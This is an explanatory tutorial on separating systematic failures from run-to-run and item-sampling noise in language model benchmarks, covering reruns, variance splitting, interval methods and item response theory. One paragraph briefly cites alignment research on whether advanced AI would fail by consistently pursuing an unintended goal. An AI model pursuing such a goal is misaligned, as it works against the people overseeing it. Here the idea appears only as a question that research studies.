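# Telling systematic failures from noise in language model evaluations

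## What must be shown before a failure counts as systematic

Developers, academics and government agencies measure language models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring each answer. A benchmark usually yields one number, the percentage of right answers. To fix a model or decide what to trust it with, people also need to know which questions it gets wrong and whether it will get similar ones wrong in future. So evaluators sort the wrong answers by topic, wording or format, and look for a kind of question on which the model does badly. They can nearly always find one, but deciding whether it is a real weakness is harder. Many of the methods for doing so come from psychology and educational testing, where people have faced the same problem with human examinees since the early twentieth century.

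In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 items once each and gets 850 right. An item is one test question together with its answer key or scoring rule. An evaluator then notices that 40 of the items contain a negation, as in "Which of these metals does not rust?" The model got only 26 of those right (65%), compared with 824 of the other 960 (85.8%).

The gap is 20.8 percentage points. To judge it, the evaluator needs its standard error, which is roughly how far such an estimate typically lands from the true value through chance alone. The usual formula for a difference between two percentages gives

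√(0.65 × 0.35 / 40 + 0.858 × 0.142 / 960) ≈ 0.076

or 7.6 points, nearly all of it due to the small group of 40. The gap divided by its standard error is z = −2.73. If negation made no difference to the model, a z that low would turn up about three times in a thousand. Plenty of people would stop here and report that the model has trouble with negation.

### What else could explain the gap

There are at least six other ways to arrive at 26 out of 40.

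A failure may come from one bad run. A run is one complete pass of a model over the items under fixed settings, and two runs of the same model can give different answers because models usually choose their words partly at random. Turning that randomness off does not fully remove the variation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. They turned off the random choice of words wherever the provider allowed it, and still found that agents able to solve a task often did not solve it on every run.

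The 40 items may also be unrepresentative by chance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmark papers, describes a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger set that would have served as well. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), accordingly separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

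The z of −2.73 already accounts, at least roughly, for a bad run and an unlucky draw, but not for the explanations that follow.

Negation items may simply be hard. If question writers tend to put a "not" in their trickiest questions, every model will do worse on them, not just the invented one. The answer key may also be wrong, since a person writing a key can misread a negation as easily as a model can. Faulty items are common enough to matter. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Scoring software can also misread a correct answer.

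All 1,000 items also used the same instructions, and another wording might have closed the gap. When Rabanser and colleagues rephrased each task's instructions five ways without changing the meaning, some models were much less robust to the rewording than others.

Lastly, the evaluator noticed the negations only after seeing the results. Three in a thousand is the right figure for someone who chose negation beforehand and looked at nothing else. Someone who sorts the same answers by 300 irrelevant properties should expect to find about one gap this large. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) takes one sensible approach to this problem, correcting its primary tests for false discoveries and treating its secondary analyses as exploratory.

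The total number of errors does not indicate which explanation is correct. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) makes this point with a shorter list of explanations, in which the same overall error can come from fixable choices of model and prompt, biases that many models share, or difficulties specific to particular material. Only 16% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most did not rule out chance, let alone distinguish between these explanations.

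### Ability, difficulty and interaction

An evaluator needs results from other models to tell whether a model failed because the items were hard or because the model is weak. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) arranges such results in a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Each entry records whether the model's answer was scored as correct. For agents, a row represents a model plus its scaffold, the software that supplies tools and handles errors, so the scaffold may have caused a failure in that row.

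Behind each entry lies a success probability, the chance that this model scores correct on this item over repeated runs. Statisticians usually work with the log-odds of that probability, ln(p / (1 − p)), because effects on this scale can add up without ever pushing a probability below 0 or above 1. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 65% has 0.62, and 85.8% has 1.80. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, splits the log-odds into three parts:

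log-odds(correct) = ability − difficulty + interaction

A model's ability is the same for every item, and an item's difficulty is the same for every model. The interaction is whatever makes a particular model do better or worse on a particular item than the model's ability and the item's difficulty would suggest. For example, a model that has memorized a question has a positive interaction with it.

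Suppose for simplicity that the invented model has log-odds of 1.80 on every ordinary item. Its 65% on the negation items then has two possible explanations. Those items could be harder by 1.18 for every model, with no interaction, or they could be no harder than the rest, with this model having an interaction of −1.18 on each of them. The model's own answers would look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the other models' results, which are in the other rows of the matrix. Item response theory models can be fitted to the full matrix to do this. A systematic failure is a part of the interaction shared by a whole kind of item.

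If every model in the matrix does equally badly on questions with negation, the errors count as question difficulty and no single model shows a systematic failure in this sense, even though all of them have a weakness that their users should know about. To find such a weakness, an evaluator needs another comparison, such as human performance or the same questions rewritten without the negation.

Large interactions seem to occur in real data. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two variants of the Mistral 7B model whose totals differed by 17 correct answers out of 5,761 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On one task of 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names, the two got 109 and 113 right. But one variant was ahead by about 30 points where the correct answer was option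 A, and the other was ahead by about 35 points where it was option C. Ability and difficulty can't explain these gaps, because the models were about equally strong and the items were the same. Luo and colleagues chose this pair from 1,348 models as an illustration, so the size of the gaps doesn't show what is typical.

### Why the model has to answer more than once

If a model answers an item only once, the observed success rate for that pair is either 0 or 1. A wrong answer may reflect a large negative interaction between the model and the item, or the model may usually get the item right and have missed it by chance. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the interaction and the chance error as perfectly confounded in such data, so no statistical method can separate them. Separating them requires giving the same model the same item several times. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026)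 gives the same reason for repeating each pairing of model and item.

Even with one answer per item, the answers to 40 items that share an interaction partly substitute for repeated runs, and their average can reveal a gap. The average cannot show how the failures are spread over the items. Suppose one version of the invented model always fails the same 14 negation items and always passes the other 26, while another has a 65% chance of passing each of the 40. Both can score 26 out of 40 on a single run, but five runs would distinguish them. The first version would have 26 items with five right answers and 14 with none. The second would have only about five items with five right answers, almost none with zero, and about 35 with a mixture.

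Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to proposed US guidance on benchmarks, argues that failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks permit targeted mitigation, whereas failures that occur on different tasks each time do not. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the pattern of each task's results across runs, not just accuracy. NIST found a milder version of this contrast in real results. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading simple tables and one on judging whether arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on each question in the table task than in the argument task, and their performance varied more from question to question.

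Some alignment researchers care about the distinction for reasons beyond test scores. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) investigated whether advanced AI would fail by consistently pursuing an unintended goal or by behaving erratically, as in an industrial accident. They usually took at least 30 samples per question and split the error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the inconsistent part. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned or acted for longer. Bias in this sense is broader than systematic failure, because a model that always gets a very hard question wrong in the same way shows bias without any interaction.

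Their result also helps explain why advice on replication varies. Stanford AIMS Lab expects little run-to-run variation on items with a plain right or wrong answer, because most models answer them nearly the same way each time. The low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured came from long tasks with many steps. An evaluator cannot safely assume that results on a new test will vary as little as they do on short questions, but a few repeated runs will show whether they do.

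### Three claims of growing strength

The weakest claim is that the model reliably fails a particular item. This requires a low success rate on that item over repeated runs and a correct answer key. That may be enough for a developer looking for a bug, but a failure caused by something peculiar to one item is no basis for predicting how the model will do on new items.

A stronger claim is that *the model fails items of this kind*, which is what "systematic failure" means here. The model must be less likely to succeed on a definable kind of item than its ability and the items' difficulty predict, and the shortfall must recur on new items, runs and wordings. A kind is definable if someone else could decide whether a new question belongs to it without first seeing how the model answers. "Questions with a negation" passes that test, but "confusing questions" probably does not. The model need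 not fail most of the time. The invented model gets 65% of its negation items right, and that would still be a systematic failure if the prediction were 85% and the shortfall kept recurring.

The strongest claim is that *the model fails these items for a stated reason*, such as overlooking the word "not". A recurring gap does not establish this, because items that share one property often share others. Luo and colleagues found that the 250 items in a task about following directions fell into two clusters according to which models did well on them. The clusters were the 145 items whose correct answer was "No" and the 105 whose correct answer was "Yes". Similarly, if most of the 40 invented negation items had "No" as the right answer, a model that leans towards "Yes" could fail them without misreading any question.

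The scoring method can also contribute to the pattern. In a separate experiment with 18 models, Luo and colleagues kept the prompts identical and determined each model's choice in two ways, from the probability it gave to each option's letter and from the probability it gave to each option's full text. Items with the same correct answer clustered more strongly under letter scoring, so some of the pattern came from the evaluator's procedure. To support a claim about what causes a failure, an evaluator has to change the supposed cause and hold everything else constant, for example by writing each question with and without the negation while keeping "Yes" and "No" answers balanced.

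### Reliability and validity

Repeated runs can establish that a test is reliable, meaning that it gives the same result again, but not that it is valid, meaning that it measures what its users claim it measures. A reliable test can easily be invalid. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. An unreliable test, however, cannot be valid, because its results are mostly noise.

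Wrong answer keys are the clearest example of a systematic error in the test rather than the model. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic measurement error as error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" when someone repeats the measurement. A wrong key fits this definition because a model that answers the question correctly will lose the point in every run. Ten more runs will only make the evaluator more confident of a weakness that does not exist.

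A test with a correct answer key can still measure the wrong thing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The models' ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions meant to detect social bias, was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. This evidence is indirect, since few benchmarks of any kind have had their validity properly tested and the other bias benchmarks may have faults of their own. Still, a model that reliably does badly on BBQ may be reasoning poorly. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

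### The order of the checks

The early checks mostly reuse the existing items, and any of them can make the later ones unnecessary. Testing on new items comes last because it takes the most work and because a set of new items is only new once. For the invented model, the evaluator would proceed like this:

1. Run the same 1,000 items several more times, and work out how much the gap could vary between runs and between different draws of items.
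2. Use other models' answers to estimate how hard each item is, and from that predict how many of the 40 this model should have got right.
3. Read the negation items, especially the 14 failures, and correct or remove any with a faulty question, key or scoring rule.
4. Compare groups of equally able models, to see whether the trouble is confined to one model family, meaning models that share a developer or base model.
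5. Vary the wording of the prompt, and the judge if a person or another model does the scoring, to find out how much of the gap depends on them.
6. Count every property that anyone tried before settling on negation, and adjust the statistical threshold to match.
7. Write new negation items, state the expected gap in advance, and test the model on them.

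## Measuring run-to-run and item-sampling noise

The first check on the negation gap is to ask the model the same questions again. The invented model got 65% of its 40 negation items right in one run, but that score could have been different because of run noise or item-sampling noise. Run noise is the variation in a score between repeated runs on the same items. Item-sampling noise is the variation that comes from which items happened to be on the test. Repeated runs separate these two kinds of noise, which are mixed together in a single run.

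### Rerun the whole slice

A slice is a subset of items that share a stated property, here the 40 items with a negation. Rerunning only the 14 that the model got wrong can make the model appear to have improved when it has not changed.

Suppose the evaluator runs all 40 items ten more times. The invented model gets 22 of them right every time and 8 wrong every time. Its results on the other 10 are mixed, with 52 right answers in 100 attempts. If each mixed item has a success probability of 0.52, the average accuracy over the slice is (22 + 10 × 0.52) / 40, or 68%.

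The model got 26 items right in the first run, presumably the 22 dependable items and 4 of the mixed ones. The 14 failures would then be the 8 hopeless items and the other 6 mixed ones. An evaluator who reran only those 14 once would see about three of them pass (6 × 0.52 = 3.1) and might report a corrected score of 29 out of 40, or 73%. An evaluator who reran them ten times and counted an item as passed if the model got it right at least once would almost certainly pass all six mixed items. The score would rise to 80%, close enough to the 85.8% on ordinary items that the weakness would seem nearly gone. Neither evaluator would retest the 4 mixed items that passed by luck, though about two of them would fail a second run.

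Results chosen for being extreme usually owe something to luck that does not carry over to a rerun, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Rerunning every item, rather than only the failures, allows lucky passes to become failures as well as unlucky failures to become passes. The new average should exclude the original run, because that run is the one that drew attention to negation.

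Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Memes in LLMs*, reran some surprising results and found that some were due to luck and others to real weakness. A result was surprising if a strong model failed an item that most models passed, or a weak model passed an item that most failed. They took the five most surprising items from each of three benchmarks and ran the models concerned on each item 20 more times. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, most of the surprises were failures by strong models. Of the seven model-item pairs retested there, three were answered correctly at least 19 times out of 20, one was answered correctly 8 times, and three were failed every time.

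On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the surprises were mostly successes by weak models. None of these models repeated its success more than 35% of the time, and none succeeded once the prompt told it not to guess. Across the three benchmarks, roughly half of the surprising results held up. Fifteen items chosen for being extreme can't establish a general rate, but they show that a striking failure seen once may be noise.

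### Splitting the variance

The size of each kind of noise follows from the item-by-item results. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard error of an average over N independent items is the square root of the variance divided by N. Let p be an item's success probability. A single score of 0 or 1 differs from the overall mean partly because the item's p differs from the mean, and partly because the score differs from p. These two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

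total variance = variance of p across items + average of p(1 − p)

The first term is item-sampling noise and the second is run noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this standard result to language model tests. Averaging over K runs divides the second term by K and leaves the first alone:

standard error = √((variance of p + average of p(1 − p) / K) / N)

For the invented model's negation items, the two terms are

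variance of p = (22 × 1² + 10 × 0.52² + 8 × 0²) / 40 − 0.68² = 0.1552

average of p(1 − p) = 10 × 0.52 × 0.48 / 40 = 0.0624

Dividing each variance by 40 and taking the square root gives an item-sampling error of 6.2 points and a run noise of about 4 points for a single run.

| Runs of the 40 items | Run noise (points) | Item-sampling noise (points) | Total standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
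| 1 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

For one run, the two terms add up to 0.2176, which is 0.68 × 0.32. When scores are 0 or 1, the sum always equals mean × (1 − mean). The variance of p is the average of p² minus the squared mean, and the average of p(1 − p) is the mean minus the average of p², so the average of p² cancels when the two are added. The textbook formula for a percentage, which the evaluator used on the first run, therefore covers both kinds of noise but doesn't give the size of each.

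Ten runs lower the standard error for this slice only from 7.4 points to 6.4, and no number of runs would lower it below 6.2. Only more negation items would do that, and halving the item-sampling error would take 160 of them. Miller advises adding runs only until the run noise is small compared with the item-sampling noise. In an example where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, run noise makes up two thirds of the variance, and four runs cut the total variance in half. In the negation slice, run noise is only 29% of the variance. Four runs would have been enough for the average, and the other six mainly help to identify which items the model reliably fails.

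The reruns barely change the evidence of a systematic failure. If the evaluator leaves the other 960 items at their single-run score of 85.8%, which has a standard error of only 1.1 points, the gap is 17.8 points with a standard error of 6.5. That gives z = −2.76, compared with −2.73 before, because the gap and its standard error shrank by similar proportions. All ten runs used the same prompt and scoring rule, so they don't measure variation from those sources, which the evaluator can estimate using generalizability theory.

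One easy mistake in this calculation is to treat the 400 answers as 400 independent items, which would give a standard error of 2.3 points. Ten answers to one question provide much less information about negation than one answer to each of ten questions.

Run noise can be estimated from the standard deviation of total scores from repeated runs, which is correct on average but very imprecise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) simulated five runs of 100 items with a 50% success probability. Estimates from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of estimates that used the spread of answers on each item. Evaluators should therefore save every answer, not just the totals.

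With few runs, it is also easy to overstate item-sampling noise. Observed success rates vary between items partly because each rate comes from only K answers. If all 40 items had the same success probability of 0.68 and the model answered each twice, the observed rates would have a variance of about 0.11, though the true variance would be zero. Subtracting the estimated run variance divided by K corrects this. When Wang compared pairs of models on MATH-500 using five runs, leaving out this correction produced errors of around 70% in the estimated item-sampling variance, and adding more items did not reduce them.

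### What ten failures show about one item

A model that fails an item in all ten runs may still be able to get it right. If its success probability is p, it fails ten independent runs with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 26%, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on p is about 26%. An item with a 10% success probability would fail all ten runs about a third of the time. Bringing the upper bound below 10% requires 29 straight failures.

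Even so, the difference between the 8 hopeless items and the 10 mixed ones matters in practice. Wang points out that sampling many answers and taking the most common can turn a modest success rate into near-certain success, provided the right answer is the most common one. A developer could get correct answers to many of the mixed items this way, or by retrying wherever software can check the answer. Neither method would help much with an item that the model almost never gets right.

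### Why temperature zero is not a solution

Some evaluators try to remove run noise by setting the temperature to zero. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token at each step. The temperature controls how random the choice among them is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

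Even when a model always picks the most probable token, it often gives different answers to the same prompt because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can come out slightly different from a + (b + c). This would not matter if the additions always happened in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, explains that servers process requests from many users in batches, and that the size of the batch can change the order. The probabilities for one user's prompt therefore depend slightly on what else the server is doing. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how a difference in the last digit can change which token the model picks when the top two are nearly tied. The rest of the answer may then be different too.

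Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how the accuracy of four small models at temperature zero varied across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one reasoning model, the standard deviation across the combinations was 9.2 points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems worth 3.3 points each, and 1.0 point on MATH-500. Doing the calculations with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones reduced these standard deviations to zero and 0.1.

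Software that performs the additions in the same order whatever the batch size also removes much of the variation. According to *DiFR* (2025), this works when the model, software and hardware all stay the same. People who use a model through a company's servers usually can't ensure that.

Even perfect repeatability would help little. Miller considers true-or-false questions that a model answers with a single token. At temperature zero, the model always gets an item with a 60% success probability right and an item with a 40% success probability wrong. If success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, run noise would vanish but the item-sampling variance would triple, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance would stay the same, but reruns could no longer reduce any of it. Temperature zero can also change the average accuracy, which would rise from 67% to 75% if success probabilities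 were spread evenly between one third and 1.

Whether a failure looks stable can depend on the sampling temperature. In the reruns by Peng and colleagues, Kimi K2 failed two MATH-500 items in all 20 attempts at temperature zero, but solved them in 25% and 15% of attempts at a temperature of 0.6. The temperature-zero answers were near-copies of one another rather than independent attempts, so the 26% bound and others like it do not apply to them. Evaluators should run the model at the temperature people will use.

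### This benchmark, or questions like it

After ten runs, the invented model's 68% has a standard error of 1.2 points as an estimate of performance on these 40 items, and 6.4 points as an estimate of performance on negation questions in general. The first figure includes only run noise and gives a 95% interval of about 66% to 70%. The second also includes item-sampling noise and gives an interval of about 56% to 80%. A claim of systematic failure is about questions in general, so it needs the wider interval. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, for basing its confidence intervals on run noise alone.

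These two targets are what NIST calls benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. NIST's full report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3), tests 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). The usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the item scores by √N, is valid for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, it makes the intervals too wide because it includes item-sampling noise that does not apply.

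Keller and colleagues also used a generalized linear mixed model, which predicts the log-odds of a right answer based on the language model and the question. The mixed model treats the questions' difficulties as draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve, whose spread it estimates from the data. In NIST's published GPQA-Diamond results, its estimates of generalized accuracy were close to those from simple averages, but its intervals were narrower. Averaging several runs per item without a mixed model gave intervals of intermediate width.

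The extra precision depends on the model's assumptions. If the questions' difficulties do not follow the assumed distribution, the intervals may be too narrow, though NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check this. The method also splits the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question, much as the calculation for the negation items did. It estimates how hard each question is as well, and these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that GPQA-Diamond's question writers assigned. An evaluator checking whether negation items are simply hard should therefore not rely on such labels.

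### Small slices

The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem (CLT) to assume that an average over many items follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this assumption is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred items. The problem also affects large benchmarks when evaluators split them into smaller parts, as they do when looking for failures.

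The usual formula fails most clearly when the observed success rate is 0% or 100%. For an item with no successes in ten runs, it gives a standard error of √(0 × 1 / 10) = 0, so the interval has zero width, as if the model were certain to fail. The Wilson interval, an alternative that most statistical software includes, runs from 0% to 28% for the same item.

Bowyer and colleagues compared methods for computing intervals around a measured accuracy, using simulated tests of 3 to 100 items with known true accuracy. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. The bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the data, also did badly. The Wilson interval did well, as did Bayesian intervals that started by treating every accuracy as equally likely. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval contained the true value often enough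 but was wider than necessary.

The choice of interval method matters only a little for the first run of the invented negation items. The usual interval for 26 out of 40 is 50% to 80%, and Wilson's is 50% to 78%. For the gap between the negation items and the rest, the usual formula gives 5.9 to 35.8 points, while a method that combines two Wilson intervals gives 7.8 to 36.5. Both intervals for the gap exclude zero, but they are so wide that the evaluator knows very little about the size of the weakness.

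The Wilson interval works only for scores of 0 or 1, so it does not fit averages over ten runs. Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian model for grouped questions can also handle repeated runs if each item is treated as a group of ten answers.

### Items that come in groups

Dividing the variance by N also assumes that the items are independent, but many are not. Reading tests include several questions about one passage, and multilingual tests repeat the same question in many languages. A model that misreads a passage may fail every question about it.

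The clustered standard error allows for this. It adds a term for every pair of items in the same group, which is positive when the model does better than average on both or worse than average on both:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1 / N²) × sum over ordered pairs in the same group of (score₁ − mean)(score₂ − mean)

Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and only 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test.

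*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports simulations of tests with 250 groups of questions, usually about a dozen questions per group. When differences between groups accounted for 30% of the variance on the log-odds scale, the clustered standard error averaged 1.4 times the ordinary one. It was 1.6 times the ordinary one at 50%, and 2.1 times at 60%, where the groups were somewhat larger.

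Suppose the 40 invented negation items were ten questions, each in four languages, and the model always gave the same result in all four. The slice would hold only ten independent observations, and the item-sampling error would double from 6.2 points to 12.5. The 17.8-point gap would no longer be convincing. An evaluator should check for related items like these before trusting any slice, especially one built from a template.

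Clustered standard errors are unreliable on small slices. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, they gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests, and only the Bayesian model for grouped questions had the right coverage at every size. Mixed models can also miss the grouping. Mandujano Reyes found that one fitted to weakly grouped data sometimes estimated the differences between groups as exactly zero.

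### Comparing two models on the same items

Evaluators can also reduce item-sampling noise by comparing the model with a second one on the same items. If both tend to score low on the same items, much of the noise cancels when the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and get 60 and 50 right. Treating the two scores as independent gives the difference a standard error of 7.0 points, so a 10-point lead could easily be luck. But if the models' results differ on only 14 questions, with the better one right on 12 and the other right on 2, the item-by-item differences have a variance of 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13. The standard error is then √(0.13 / 100), or 3.6 points, which puts the same lead almost three standard errors from zero.

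Wang applied paired comparison to more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks, mostly in coding, mathematics and general knowledge. For most benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models was about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. Run noise was usually larger than item-sampling noise. On MATH-500, item-sampling noise was typically less than half the run noise. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, it was about a sixth of the run noise in a comparison of two training runs that started from the same version of a model.

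This differs from the negation slice, where item-sampling noise was the larger of the two, because that slice concerned a single model. Under the curve Wang fits to success probabilities, run noise and item-sampling noise each make up half of one model's variance. When two models have the same success probability on every item, their item-sampling halves cancel in the difference between their scores. Their run-noise halves add up to the full variance of one model, so the two standard errors match.

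Repeated runs help much more in a paired comparison than in an unpaired one. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and Wang estimates that two models scoring near 50% on it must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable if each answers once and the analysis ignores pairing. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

The benefit of pairing varies between benchmarks. Wang found that pairing helped less on multiple-choice tests where models score close to chance, because different models' lucky guesses do not tend to fall on the same questions. Mandujano Reyes compared six small models, with accuracies between 24% and 29%, on 1,497 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference only from about 1.6 points to 1.3. The number of model pairs that differed significantly, before correcting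 for multiple comparisons, was 5 out of 15 with or without pairing. Wang did not adjust the measurements for grouped items.

An evaluator investigating negation can pair two models' results by subtracting the second model's score from the first's on each of the 1,000 items, then compare the average difference on the 40 negation items with the average on the other 960. If negation makes questions harder by the same amount for both models, the two averages should be about the same.

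That reasoning holds only if the models are about equally strong. Suppose negation simply makes items harder, lowering every model's log-odds by 1.18. The invented model would fall from 85.8% to 65%, but a model that gets 98% of ordinary items right would fall only to 94%. The invented model would then wrongly appear to have a special weakness of about 17 points, and rerunning the evaluation would not remove this error.

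## Working out which failures to expect with item response theory

Subtracting one model's scores from another's can mislead because the same increase in difficulty lowers the scores of stronger and weaker models by different amounts. Item response theory (IRT) avoids this problem by predicting every answer in the response matrix from the language model's ability and the item's properties. For the invented model, IRT gives a success probability for each of the 40 negation items. The sum of these probabilities is the score the evaluator should expect if this model has no more trouble with negation than other models do.

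### From one parameter to four

Versions of IRT differ in how many numbers describe each item. They all use the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability:

logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The one-parameter logistic model (1PL), also known as the Rasch model, describes an item only by its difficulty, b. A language model with ability θ gets the item right with probability

logistic(θ − b)

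This is the earlier formula for the log-odds with the interaction left out. A language model whose ability equals an item's difficulty succeeds on that item half the time. If one language model's ability is 1 higher than another's, its odds of success are 2.7 times as high on every item.

Under the 1PL, the total score contains all the information a language model's answers carry about its ability, so it makes no difference which items the language model got right. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, points out that reporting only an average score is justified only if this holds.

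The two-parameter version (2PL) gives each item a discrimination, a, as well:

logistic(a(θ − b))

An item's discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose one model's ability is 1 below an item's difficulty and another's is 1 above it. Their success probabilities are 12% and 88% if a = 2, but 38% and 62% if a = 0.5. An item with zero discrimination does not separate models at all, perhaps because it is too hard for all of them or because it is faulty.

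Such items can be common. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted a 2PL to answers from about 6,500 models on each subject of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The fitted discrimination was zero for 121 of the 270 items in high school mathematics, but for only 5 of the 193 in high school government and politics. Most of the models came from an archived leaderboard, so today's models might give different results.

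The three-parameter version (3PL) allows for guessing by adding a lower limit, c:

c + (1 − c) × logistic(a(θ − b))

With four options, c should be about 0.25 if weak models guess at random. But if most weak models favour option A, c will be higher on items where A is correct.

The four-parameter version (4PL) adds an upper limit, d, for items that even the strongest models sometimes fail:

c + (d − c) × logistic(a(θ − b))

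A low upper limit can point to a wrong answer key.

Adding parameters almost always improves a model's fit to the data it was fitted on, so a better fit alone is weak evidence that the parameters are needed. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits these versions to 53 response matrices from multilingual tests. The 2PL fitted better than the 1PL on all 53, as expected, since the 1PL is a special case of it. The 3PL fitted better than the 2PL on only 43 and very slightly worse on the other 10, probably because the guessing parameter is hard to estimate.

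A fairer comparison penalizes each version for its extra parameters. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, using up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the 1PL on all eight. Under AIC, a common penalized measure of fit, the 3PL improved on the 2PL for one benchmark and the 4PL for none. Under BIC, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily, the 2PL was good enough for all eight. But the language models wrote free-text replies, so there was little guessing for the 3PL to model, and it may be more useful on multiple-choice tests.

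None of these formulas determines where zero lies on the ability scale or how large a unit is. Adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every θ − b unchanged. In the 2PL, doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving all the discriminations also leaves every prediction unchanged. Data can't settle these choices, so the software has to follow a convention, commonly that the abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

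An ability of 1.2 therefore has meaning only relative to the models in that matrix, and adding weak models would raise it. The negation check requires only the success probabilities, which do not depend on the convention.

### Fitting the response matrix

The evaluator first collects many other models' answers to the same 1,000 items. Items that every model passes or every model fails don't help distinguish between models, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed them before fitting the item response model.

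A useful check at this stage is whether the matrix has roughly the order that IRT assumes. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) compares every pair of models item by item and measures how often the stronger model does worse. It does the same for pairs of items, and accepts a matrix only if both rates are at most 0.3. When models have answered each item several times, the fit uses the number of correct answers.

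The software then searches for the abilities and item parameters that make the observed answers most probable. One method starts from a rough guess at the item parameters and finds the best ability for each language model. It then holds those abilities fixed, finds the best parameters for each item, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Takayama and Shimizu used this method and warn that it may stop at a solution that is not the best. Luo and colleagues tried extra starting points to see whether their results changed.

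Marginal maximum likelihood, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, treats the language models' abilities as draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve. It estimates the item parameters by averaging over that distribution, then estimates each model's ability.

Either method can give very inaccurate estimates for items with little data. If all the stronger models happen to get an item right and all the weaker ones get it wrong, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. A prior that makes extreme values less likely prevents this.

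Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether priors help by splitting their models randomly into halves and fitting each half separately. Without priors, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the second half on one benchmark and 38% on another. With priors, the figures were 68% and 76%. Each half had at most 96 models, so the same check is worth running on a matrix of that size or smaller.

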